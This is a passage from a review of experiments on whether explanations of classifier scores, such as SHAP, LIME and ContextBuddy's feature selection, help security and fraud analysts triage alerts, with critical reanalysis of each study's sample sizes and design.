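Case 4 is a bigger problem because the researchers list it as a trivial false alarm but call it "a true alarm" in a footnote. Windows computers regularly contact a Microsoft address to check that they are online, and one machine had generated over 31,000 such events in a day. The researchers describe this traffic as benign, but the footnote adds that this particular machine should never have produced it.

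If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who called the alarm false were wrong and the other three were right. The number of correct decisions would fall from 60 to 54 (75%). Analysts would have dismissed true alarms 12 or 13 times in 36 decisions, instead of about 4 times in 24. One of the three was among the best performers in the study and made no other decision that was scored as wrong.

The two descriptions more likely use different definitions. Nobody was attacking, but the machine was misconfigured and somebody should have looked at it, and SOCs differ in how they classify such alerts. Case 6 is similarly ambiguous. Moosmann and colleagues quote, as good reasoning, an answer that attributes the script to a penetration test, which would make the alert a benign trigger.

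### Intuition or poor wording

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts relied on intuition, experience or rules of thumb rather than explicit reasoning. Some of the evidence supports this. In Case 2, the alarm was false because a firewall rule explicitly allowed the developers' traffic, but some participants confirmed they had judged it false because it felt normal. In Case 5, analysts often cited unrelated events or made false assumptions about what the user was doing, errors that better writing wouldn't have fixed.

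The researchers acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The analysts had about five minutes per case, which most said was too little, and no reward for writing well. The only accepted explanation for Case 2 was "developer test", and one reviewer at first rejected even that as too vague. The count also combines wrong explanations, which suggest that the analyst misunderstood the event, with vague ones, which may only mean that she was in a hurry.

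Judging by their decisions, the analysts may have known more than they wrote. Four of the twelve got all six decisions right, which someone tossing a coin would do only once in 64 attempts. One of these four gave only one acceptable explanation. That analyst may have known the answers but written too little, or may have had a good instinct for what is normal on the network, and the study can't distinguish between the two. A better test would be to change one fact, for example by removing the scanner from the machine database, and see whether analysts change their decision.

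An instinct for what is normal helps, but would fail when an attack looks routine, as with 3CX. The three best performers instead compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the machine database and looked for related activity. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or the database. They couldn't find it quickly enough, which is a good reason to put such facts next to the alert.

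Poor written reasons would also limit any tool that retrieves past cases, regardless of what the analysts were thinking. If the SOC had stored these 72 answers, a later analyst who looked up a similar alert would usually have found the correct verdict, but would have found a correct reason less than a third of the time. For Case 2, she might have found the answer "download Ubuntu", which the reviewers rejected because this SOC treats such downloads as suspicious. If she had used it as a precedent, she could have closed an alert that needed investigating.

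## Experiments with security analysts

Few experiments have examined how people who sort security alerts use explanations. Most are small, and several recorded opinions instead of decisions.

### A live deployment at Sandia

The most realistic test took place in a working SOC. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2022 Sandia National Laboratories paper by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes giving explanations to a team of eleven analysts who took weekly turns as the main responder. A model classified PDF files and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new explanation was a bar chart of the ten features that most influenced the verdict, as calculated with Tree SHAP. Red bars marked features that pushed the verdict towards malicious, and green bars marked those that pushed it towards benign.

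The analysts worked mainly in an incident tracking system, where they read alerts, saw the model's verdict and recorded their decisions. To see the explanation, they had to switch to a separate file-scanning program and open a menu.

The researchers added code to the scanning program that recorded each time an analyst clicked on the explanation or moved the cursor over it. The tracking system already recorded who viewed an alert, when, and whether anyone promoted it to an "event" for deeper investigation. A script replaced the usernames with aliases and combined both sets of records into a timeline for each file. This method didn't interrupt anyone, which matters in a SOC, but it can't show whether an analyst who opened the chart understood it.

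The logs cover 36 days before the new chart arrived and 43 days after. The analysts handled 2,834 alerts from the model and promoted 17. An older, less organised explanation was available before the new chart, so the study compares two explanations and has no period without one. Analysts opened the older explanation in two of nine events and the new chart in two of eight.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the evidence for this is very thin. They compared the analysts' conclusions with the model's verdict for only four events, and this comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy. The analysts agreed with the model on three of these events, and on the fourth the model was uncertain. Across all 17 events, the analysts agreed with the model 15 times, so there was little disagreement for an explanation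 to resolve.

The figures on time are no more reliable. Events in which somebody opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it. The later average is so high because it covers only two events, and one of them stayed open for almost a day. Nobody knows how much of that time an analyst spent working on it.

The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote. These matter most for sorting false positives, since explanations that saved a minute on each would have saved 47 hours in total.

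### Why the analysts ignored the chart

Nyre-Yu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the chart's location. They had expected this problem and held a day of training, but some analysts missed the training and later said that was why they didn't use the chart.

The researchers' main explanation is that checking a detector's reasoning was never part of the analysts' job. Several detectors examined each file, and other software automatically blocked malware that was easy to recognise. This left analysts with the hard files, on which the detectors often gave conflicting results. Working out why a detector had flagged or cleared a file took longer than looking at the file itself. The researchers conclude that their assumption that the model's rationale would help with triage was "a false premise".

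That account is plausible and fits what practitioners say in interviews, but the logs show only that analysts rarely opened the chart. The explanation may have been unhelpful, or it may have been helpful but in the wrong place. Showing the same chart next to the verdict in the tracking system would have been a fairer test.

The researchers also sent the team a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction, but only one analyst replied. Even so, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper on the deployment, says in its abstract that the tools increased trust. The 2022 version says only that the tools were "intended to increase trust".

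*SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), a longer report on the same project, reproduces the single reply. The analyst agreed strongly that the explanation showed how the model works, but disagreed strongly that it showed how accurate the model is and disagreed somewhat that it helped in judging when to trust the model. One reply can't represent a team, but one would expect this problem with a score explanation.

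Three people who trained or supported the models were more interested. Their work includes finding wrong predictions and choosing files to add to the training data, so they have a reason to ask why the model made a mistake. In interviews they asked for the model's confidence, which the chart didn't show, and the total weight of evidence on each side, because the top ten features were only a small part of the calculation.

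The deployment tests one of the four conditions for a useful explanation, that analysts can use it in the time available. Analysts in this SOC mostly didn't use the explanations. They opened them only four times, so the logs give almost no evidence of whether the explanations separated attacks from benign files or led anyone to accept a wrong verdict.

### Novices judging spam

Before the deployment, Smith and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the data from 200 who were attentive. Each participant saw 80 emails, half of them spam, and judged whether each one was spam.

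Participants saw each email's sender name and subject line, whether it contained a link, an attachment or a photo, and a model's verdict. They didn't see the email's text. For four-fifths of the emails they also saw SHAP values for three or seven features, such as spelling mistakes or an urgent tone, in either a graph or a table. The verdict was right for half of the emails shown to one group of participants and for 70 of the 80 emails (88%) shown to the other.

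The explanations made no difference to overall accuracy. With the less accurate model, participants were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 57% or 58% with one. With the more accurate model, they were right 73% of the time without an explanation and between 72% and 74% with one. These participants would have been right 88% of the time if they had accepted all of the model's verdicts.

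People took about 3.8 seconds to answer correctly without an explanation and 4.2 seconds with the seven-feature table. The other displays were not significantly slower than no explanation.

More worryingly, when the 88% model labelled spam as harmless, participants caught fewer of these errors if they saw an explanation with the verdict than if they saw the verdict alone. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four displays. In a SOC, the equivalent mistake would be closing the alert on a real attack because the explanation made the wrong verdict more convincing.

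There are two reasons for caution. Because the model was so accurate, each participant saw only one missed spam email per display, and the researchers noticed the effect while looking through many combinations of error type, model and display. The explanations were also artificial. To create a wrong verdict, the researchers reversed the label on an email that the model had classified correctly but kept the original SHAP values, so a missed spam email appeared with the explanation for a spam verdict. A real model's error would come with values that supported it, and might mislead people more.

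Participants trusted the two models about equally, even though one was much more accurate. The group whose model was right 88% of the time gave it an average trust score of 29.2 out of 40, and the group whose model was right half of the time gave it 29.4. Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn how accurate their model was. Analysts who rarely find out that they closed an alert about a real attack are in a similar position.

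The experiment tests whether explanations help people separate harmful from harmless items, whether people can read the explanations quickly, and whether they still reject wrong advice. SHAP values did not help people separate the items, added at most a little time, and may have made wrong advice harder to reject. It is uncertain how far these results apply to analysts, who could open the email and investigate the sender, and would know more about attacks than most people on Mechanical Turk.

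### Analysts' views of SHAP and LIME

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, a 2022 study from Norway, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten staff in direct or supporting roles at one SOC and showed them two alerts about network scanning. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single source sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and the interviewees saw it without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation listed the three highest-scoring features, next to a summary of the training data and a short description in words.

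The interviewees thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyze. They found the rule easier to understand, which is unsurprising, since most worked with such rules every day and could read exactly what had triggered this one. The neural network's alert seemed to require more knowledge, partly because it involved more features.

One analyst liked the explanations because they showed features "I never would have thought of checking", and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. The top entry in the SHAP table was a value called "no next header for IPv6". An unfamiliar feature like this might be a clue that analysts have been missing or an accident of the training data. The interviewees could not find out which, because the alert was an example and not a case they could investigate.

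Many interviewees wanted to know more about the model than the SHAP and LIME explanations included. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had assumed that analysts would prefer not to see such details. A SOC could easily supply some of this information, such as how often the model's past alerts had been correct. An analyst could judge the probability of an attack better from that figure than from three feature scores.

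The study did not measure accuracy or actual time, so it is evidence about what analysts expect to find usable. The same is true of work by Durojaye and Naiseh, who asked nine technical experts to rate an intrusion detector with LIME explanations. More than half considered the model reliable, and a third were unsure.

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that analysts were confused when SHAP and LIME disagreed about a Python file, and also misunderstood what an explanation was. Even after the researchers explained the difference between the model and the explanation, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. The analysts also found it burdensome to inspect the highlighted words in every file, and asked for something higher-level that would interrupt them less.

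One file in the tool's list, "uses_np_no_ml.py", is a promising case for a proper test. It received a score of 87.4% for containing machine-learning code, but its name suggests that it uses NumPy, a common mathematics library, without any machine learning, which would make the score a false positive. Highlighting the NumPy reference could help a user recognise the mistake, because the user can check what the code does in the rest of the file on the same screen. Suh and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They report that people found any kind of explanation helpful and became more confident in using AI, though greater confidence is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

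### A tool that prompts analysts for evidence

In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) at Eindhoven University of Technology proposed a fixed process for investigating an alert. The analyst checks whether the detection rule is relevant to the customer, looks for related alerts, reads the logs and learns what the targeted machine does, then looks for evidence that an attack succeeded. Following the process raised junior analysts' odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who would otherwise be right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) would be right 80% of the time (4 to 1).

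Kersten, Darré and colleagues then built the process into the software of a commercial SOC in Eindhoven (*A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, 2025). The tool has a tab for each stage, and analysts can use the tabs in any order. It helps the analyst assemble an event explanation but doesn't explain a detector's score. This help might have been useful to the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study, who often couldn't find facts that were already in their logs.

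Four of the SOC's analysts each tried the tool on ten alerts while thinking aloud. The researchers used a copy of the SOC's normal system, with two and a half weeks of data from a customer with more than 1,500 machines. Of the 20 alerts in the pool, ten were harmless or unsuccessful attempts from the real data, and ten came from malware attacks that the researchers had inserted. An experienced analyst supplied the correct classifications. This part of the study mainly checked whether the tool fitted the way analysts work, without a comparison group.

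The comparison involved 57 students on an advanced security course from which the SOC recruits its junior staff. All of them investigated the same three alerts, some with the tool and some without. One alert came from a backdoor contacting its controller, and the other two did not merit escalation. The researchers then assessed how well each student had understood the events. Students who used the tool understood them more accurately and took no longer.

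This is encouraging evidence that structured context is usable in the time available. It is weaker evidence that the tool helps separate attacks from benign events, because a student can describe an event better without changing their decision about it. Three alerts also cover very little of what a SOC handles.

The team then ran a trial in the SOC itself. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) first observed five junior analysts, all interns with about three months' experience, carry out 400 investigations without the tool. The alerts came from the SOC's own customers, except for 22 from ten inserted attacks. The analysts often relied on assumptions instead of looking at all the relevant evidence, and they moved between screens in no clear order.

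Four other analysts then carried out 36 investigations with the tool. On alerts about real attacks, they gathered more of the relevant information with fewer actions. The setting makes this result more convincing than that of the student trial, but different people worked with and without the tool. With four in one group and five in the other, one unusually methodical analyst could account for much of the difference. Fewer actions probably means less time, although an analyst may think for a long time between clicks.

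### ContextBuddy: a shorter list of features

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest improvement in both accuracy and speed. ContextBuddy is software from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that chooses which information to show with an alert. Of the thirteen people in the trial, ten had technical knowledge of networks, but only one had ever used an intrusion detection system.

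Each participant classified network traffic from a research dataset into one of six classes. Four were attacks: two kinds of password guessing, probing, and cryptocurrency-mining malware. The other two, "benign" and "background", were harmless. A dashboard compared the values in the alert with typical past values, and a chart of SHAP values showed the evidence for and against each class. The software did not recommend an answer.

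Participants worked in three modes, with four alerts in each:

| | All features | Features chosen by ContextBuddy | Participant can switch between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34 of 52 (65.4%) | 45 of 52 (86.5%) | 34 of 52 (65.4%) |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Attack the classifier had recognised | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless event it had recognised | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
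| Harmless event it had called an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Attack it had called harmless | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

With ContextBuddy's selection, participants' accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points, which Singh and colleagues describe as a 21.1% improvement. This means participants gave 32% more correct answers. They were also 24% faster. The differences in accuracy and time were both statistically significant, although the paper calls the time difference marginal.

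Seven of the eleven extra correct answers were on false positives, where the score rose from 0 to 7 out of 13. This is the most relevant result in the table because real alert queues consist almost entirely of false positives.

Unfortunately, the result depends on two alerts. About half of the participants saw one alert with all features and the other with ContextBuddy's selection, and the rest saw the reverse. Both alerts were background traffic that the classifier had narrowly mistaken for password guessing. It gave password guessing a probability of 39% and background 38% for one alert, and 40% and 33% for the other. Selecting the right features might be enough to correct a mistake this close but not help when the classifier is confident in a false positive.

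The scoring also makes the result harder to apply to triage. A participant who labelled background traffic "benign" was marked wrong, although an analyst who did the same would correctly close the alert. The published percentages don't separate this harmless mistake from calling the traffic an attack, so some of the 13 people who failed on the false positive with all features may have made a decision that a SOC would have accepted.

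### Context or explanation?

The dashboard displayed evidence for and against every class, but participants apparently had SHAP charts in all three modes. They rated their use of explanations at 4.06 out of 5 with all features and 4.19 with ContextBuddy's selection, and they rated their trust in the explanations in both. If so, the trial doesn't compare people who had explanations with people who didn't, which is a reason not to credit the explanations for its results.

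The main difference was the number of features. The dataset has 83, in groups such as packet counts, timing and payload size, and ContextBuddy showed only the groups it considered relevant. Singh and colleagues conclude that this helped people focus, which would also explain why they were faster. (Context here means more measurements of the same traffic, so the trial says little about asset records and change requests.)

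But the explanations weren't quite the same in the two modes. ContextBuddy uses a separate classifier for each combination of feature groups, so choosing different features also changes the SHAP values. Participants may have done better because the evidence they saw pointed to the right class more often.

Some of the figures fit this idea. On its own, ContextBuddy classified nine of the twelve alerts in the trial correctly, including one of the three false positives. If that one was among the two that participants saw with ContextBuddy's selection, about half of them would have been right simply by choosing the class with the most evidence, and 7 of 13 were right. But when participants had all the features, 11 of 13 recognised an attack that the classifier had labelled harmless, so they didn't always agree with it.

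A better trial would have four groups, which would see either all features or selected features, with or without SHAP charts. Comparing the groups would show whether the charts help, whether the selection helps, and whether people need both.

The trial tests whether selected features and explanations together separate attacks from benign events, and whether people can use them quickly. It includes some alerts that the classifier got wrong, so it also gives some evidence about whether people reject bad advice. It doesn't measure how faithful the explanations are.

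### Why the interactive mode did worse

When participants could switch between ContextBuddy's selection and all the features, accuracy fell back to 65.4% and the time saving almost disappeared. Singh and colleagues had expected them to do best in this condition.

Participants said afterwards that they had treated the two views as two versions of the software. When both views pointed to the same class, every participant chose it and was right. When the views differed, some participants followed ContextBuddy and others relied on their own reading of the full list. Suh and colleagues' users had the same trouble with SHAP and LIME. A second view is of little use to novices who have no basis for choosing between the two.

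But the trial can't show that switching caused the drop. The mode with switching always came last in a session of 90 to 120 minutes, so participants may have been tired. It also always used the same four alerts, and its false positive was much harder than the other two. The classifier gave the wrong class, probing, a probability of 56% and the correct class only 13%. All 13 participants might have failed on this alert in any mode. The researchers also suggest that experts might benefit from a choice that confused novices.

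### The simulated analysts

The same paper reports a second set of results, from simulated analysts, which is easy to confuse with the results of the human trial. Singh and colleagues had no records of real analysts at work, so they trained software agents to stand in for them. An agent received a few facts about an alert and could request further groups of features before a classifier made the decision. The agent earned points for correct and confident answers and lost points for repeated requests. ContextBuddy learned which features to suggest by imitating the agents' requests.

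When the agents worked with ContextBuddy on new alerts, the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. On the first dataset, false positives fell by 35% to 80%. In about 15 cases an agent abandoned a correct answer after taking a suggestion.

An agent accepted a suggestion when the extra features made the classifier more confident. It didn't read an explanation, get tired or misunderstand a chart. The simulation therefore shows that ContextBuddy can choose useful inputs for a classifier, which is a reasonable first step. It is not evidence about people, and ContextBuddy has yet to learn from a human analyst, as it was designed to do.

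### What samples of this size can detect

The studies differ too much for an average across them to mean anything.

| Study | Sample | Expertise | Realism | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | 11 analysts, 17 events | Working analysts | Live SOC | Measured only agreement with the model | No usable comparison |
| Smith and colleagues, spam | 200 people, 80 emails each | Novices | Email summaries without the text | No overall change | Up to 0.4 seconds slower per email |
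| Eriksson and Grov | 10 interviews | SOC staff | Two example alerts | Not measured | Staff saw no advantage |
| Suh and colleagues | Informal demonstrations | Analysts and stakeholders | Prototype tool | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kersten and colleagues, student trial | 57 students, 3 alerts each | Trainees | Copy of a SOC's system | Better understanding of events | No extra time |
| Kersten and colleagues, field study | 9 analysts, 436 investigations | Junior analysts | Real alerts and inserted attacks | More relevant evidence found on attacks | Fewer actions |
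| Singh and colleagues, selected features | 13 people, 4 alerts per mode | Mostly novices | Research dataset | 65.4% to 86.5% | 187 to 142 seconds |

The Sandia deployment was so small that it could have missed a large increase in how often analysts opened explanations. They opened the old explanation in two of nine events, and would have had to open the new one in seven of eight for a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test) to distinguish the difference from chance. The results do rule out the enthusiasm that the researchers had hoped for.

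An experiment with 57 students in two equal groups has a good chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to about 83% on a yes-or-no question, but would probably miss one from 50% to 65%. ContextBuddy's 13 participants were enough to detect a gain of 21 points because each person worked in both modes, which removes much of the variation between people. Adding participants would not have fixed the shortage of alerts, because even a thousand people judging the same two false positives would show precisely only how people respond to those two.

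None of these trials could detect a 2% rise in missed attacks, which was enough to cancel the savings in the earlier worked example. With ContextBuddy's selection, participants misclassified one of 26 attacks. Even if those answers were independent, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 20%.

Suppose analysts wrongly close 10% of real attacks without explanations and 12% with them. An experiment would need about 3,800 decisions on real attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. If every analyst judged 20 attacks, each group would need about 190 analysts, far more than any SOC in these studies employs.

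Working SOCs could collect the decisions gradually instead. Sandia's logging took none of the analysts' time, and the Eindhoven team has shown that researchers can insert attacks into a SOC's data without attacking any machine. If ten SOCs each inserted 15 attacks a week and showed explanations on a random half of their alerts, they would have enough decisions in about a year.

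## Experiments with fraud analysts

The best-controlled experiments on score explanations come from payment-fraud review. A model scores each online purchase for the risk that the card is stolen. Software approves low-risk purchases and refuses high-risk ones, and a fraud analyst decides the rest. This work resembles triage because the analyst spends about a minute on each purchase and most of the customers she reviews are honest.

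### How fraud review differs from alert triage

The two main experiments used the same large online merchant, whose model scored purchases from 0 to 1,000. The software approved purchases below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refused those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the purchases in between, about 15% of which were fraudulent. Fraud is much more common in this queue than attacks are in a queue with 1% precision. This queue also contains the cases the model is least certain about, whereas a SOC's queue includes the highest-scoring alerts.

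Fraud analysts usually learn about frauds they missed, because the owner of a stolen card is likely to dispute the charge. Wrong refusals are harder to discover, because a payment that never went through can't lead to a dispute. In live work, fraud analysts get regular feedback that includes cases they misjudged, while SOC analysts often get no such feedback.

A wrong refusal loses the merchant money as well as taking a few minutes of an analyst's time. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, using the merchant's data and conversations with its analysts. On a $100 purchase, a wrong refusal has a 50% chance of losing the sale, for an average cost of $50, and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth $300, which adds $30. A missed fraud costs about $300, because the merchant loses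 the goods, refunds the money, pays a fee and may attract more fraud.

With these figures, the analyst should refuse a purchase if the chance of fraud is above 80 ÷ 380, or about 21%. This threshold is closer to the 9% for automatically removing a file than to the 0.1% for checking an alert. It is also above the average chance of fraud in the queue, so she should approve a purchase unless something about it looks worse than usual.

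### A first test with students

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), co-written by a researcher from the Dutch bank Rabobank, tested SHAP on simpler data. A model used five facts from census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main accuracy test, 102 students judged whether the model was right about ten people it had flagged, first without SHAP values and then with them.

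The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. However, with only five facts per person, SHAP had little to pick out.

A second experiment, with 57 people and 13 facts per case, also found no significant effect on accuracy, but SHAP did change what people paid attention to. In one case about a pupil's maths grade, 2 of the 20 people who didn't see SHAP mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who did.

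### Three analysts and 1,300 purchases

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first of the two experiments at the merchant. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Three professional analysts used the fraud-prevention system they already knew to approve or refuse real purchases from November 2019.

The analysts first saw only the purchase data, such as addresses and payment history, and then the data with the model's score. In the last stage they also saw an explanation from LIME or from one of two methods for decision trees, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six features, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it. Analysts reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method.

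In the table, recall is the share of frauds the analysts refused, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest purchases they refused.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per purchase | Accuracy recalculated for 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | 72.1% |
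| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 80.5% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 79.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 78.1% |

Adding the score to the data made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, and analysts were still faster than with the data alone. But no difference between the score alone and the score with an explanation was statistically significant. The drop in accuracy from adding the score was significant only by the study's lenient standard, which accepted a 10% risk of a false finding.

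The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations.

The main problem is that the researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. The analysts were used to a queue with far less fraud, and they approved about three-quarters or more of the purchases in every condition. Approving that many would be sensible in their normal work, but in this experiment it meant missing most of the fraud.

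The last column of the table shows the effect on accuracy if 15% of the purchases had been fraudulent and the analysts had kept the same recall and false-positive rate. Analysts would have done better with any of the three explanation methods than with the data alone, because those who saw explanations refused fewer honest customers. The ranking therefore depends on a fraud rate that the researchers chose.

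### A second experiment closer to the real job

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same merchant, model and three analysts, but with purchases the analysts hadn't seen before. They changed the following parts of the design:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Possible decisions | Approve or refuse | Approve, refuse or escalate to a senior analyst |
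| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Control explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

The new measure weights each mistake by the value of the purchase (*v*) and the costs described above:

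revenue lost = (sum of 0.8*v* over wrong refusals + sum of 3*v* over missed frauds) ÷ (sum of 4*v* over all honest purchases)

The 4 is the purchase plus future purchases worth three times as much. (The paper sets the cost of a missed fraud at −3, but its published results make sense only if the cost is added as 3.) Escalated purchases count as correct decisions, with a ten-minute penalty.

Accuracy would be a poor measure of performance in this queue. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition, but would lose about 13% of the possible revenue if frauds and honest purchases had the same average value. The real analysts lost between 8.9% and 11.6%.

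| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Escalated | Time | Time without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
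| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows that about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved came from fewer escalations and only about six from the analysts' own work.

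This time the score made analysts significantly more accurate. They refused fewer honest customers but caught about the same share of fraud. Because missed fraud accounts for most of the lost revenue, the loss hardly changed. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change accuracy or revenue. Decisions took significantly longer with explanations, by 16 seconds for TreeSHAP and 14 seconds for TreeInterpreter.

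### Why the conclusions changed

The 2021 experiment suggested that the score harmed analysts' decisions and that explanations partly offset the harm. The 2022 experiment found no such harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion and attribute it to the experimental design. They are right that the first experiment was a poor guide to the merchant's real work, but they overstate the contrast on explanations, because they describe the earlier gain in accuracy as statistically significant when Jesus and colleagues reported that it wasn't.

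The fraud rate explains only part of the change between 2021 and 2022. After recalculation for 15% fraud, the 2021 accuracy with data alone is 77.0%, close to the 76.6% that analysts achieved in 2022. But the recalculated accuracy with the score is 72.1%, compared with 82.2% in 2022. This difference might come from the option to escalate, the analysts' expectations, or chance in a sample of 200. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell from the experiments which one mattered.

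Both experiments also ran the stages in the same order, with data alone first and explanations last. In 2022, analysts approved 72% of purchases in the first stage and 86% in the final condition. Some of that increase could have come from practice or boredom. But practice would normally make people faster, so it can't easily account for why analysts were slower with explanations.

### Explanations that were poor on purpose

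Any list of features could have made analysts look at the purchase more carefully, so better results with TreeSHAP than with the score alone would not have shown that the content of the explanation helped. The two control conditions tested for this effect. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the card number or whether the price contained a 4.

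The real explanations didn't improve decisions, but the controls suggest that analysts spend time on an explanation whatever it contains. Without the escalation penalty, they took about 10 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, 11 with random features and 15 with irrelevant ones.

Analysts were faster overall with random features, which they saw near the end of the experiment, than with TreeSHAP, the first method they saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this is because analysts learned to ignore explanations. The times without the escalation penalty don't support this. They were 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features, so the overall difference came from escalations.

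The analysts could tell that the control explanations were bad. They rated the available information lower than when they had no explanation, but they didn't escalate more purchases. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their performance. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. LIME had the highest loss of revenue, though the difference in revenue wasn't significant.

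Recall may be an exception to the finding that explanations made no difference. It was 49% with the score alone, 38% to 41% with real explanations and 30% with irrelevant features. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop with a real explanation amounts to seven or eight more missed frauds and could easily be chance. The drop with irrelevant features is harder to attribute to chance, but it is one of dozens of comparisons and came late in the experiment.

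### Whether 16 seconds matters

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced the system's value to the merchant because they slowed decisions without improving them. This conclusion depends on how small an improvement the experiment could have detected. At $60 an hour, the extra 16 seconds per review costs 27 cents. If the average purchase is $100, the possible revenue per reviewed purchase is 85% of $400, or $340, so reducing the loss by one percentage point would be worth $3.40. Even if the merchant kept only a tenth of that as profit, an explanation would pay for itself if it reduced the loss by about 0.8 of a point.

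The experiment was too small to detect such an improvement. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) recalculated the analysts' results with 90% confidence intervals. The interval was 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. The results give no reason to expect a benefit from explanations, but they don't rule out one large enough to justify the extra time.

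### Explaining an honest purchase

Martin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simulated users could have predicted the experiment's result. For each type of explanation, they trained a separate model to predict fraud from everything an analyst would have seen, using 1,000 purchases for training and 500 for testing. The simulated users lost 9.7% of revenue without an explanation, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. None of these differences was distinguishable from chance.

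This result agrees with the one for human analysts, but it shows only whether the information is useful to a model, as with ContextBuddy's simulated analysts. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the original fraud score did.

Another part of the study is more relevant to false positives. Martin and colleagues interviewed the three analysts from the 2022 experiment and asked them to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each feature mattered for each reason they might give for a decision. For example, an analyst might call a purchase fraudulent because of a suspicious address. The researchers then checked how highly the analysts had rated the six features in each explanation.

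Depending on the explanation method, the average rating was between 2.05 and 2.21 for fraudulent purchases and between 1.22 and 1.28 for legitimate ones. The analysts said that all the features mattered about equally when a purchase was legitimate.

This is a natural result of how people clear a case. A mismatched address can be a good reason to suspect fraud, but a matching one is rarely enough to prove that a customer is honest. The analyst has to see that the address, device and payment history fit together. A list of six features can point to something suspicious, but it leaves out most of what she would use to approve the purchase. SOC analysts have the same difficulty with benign alerts.

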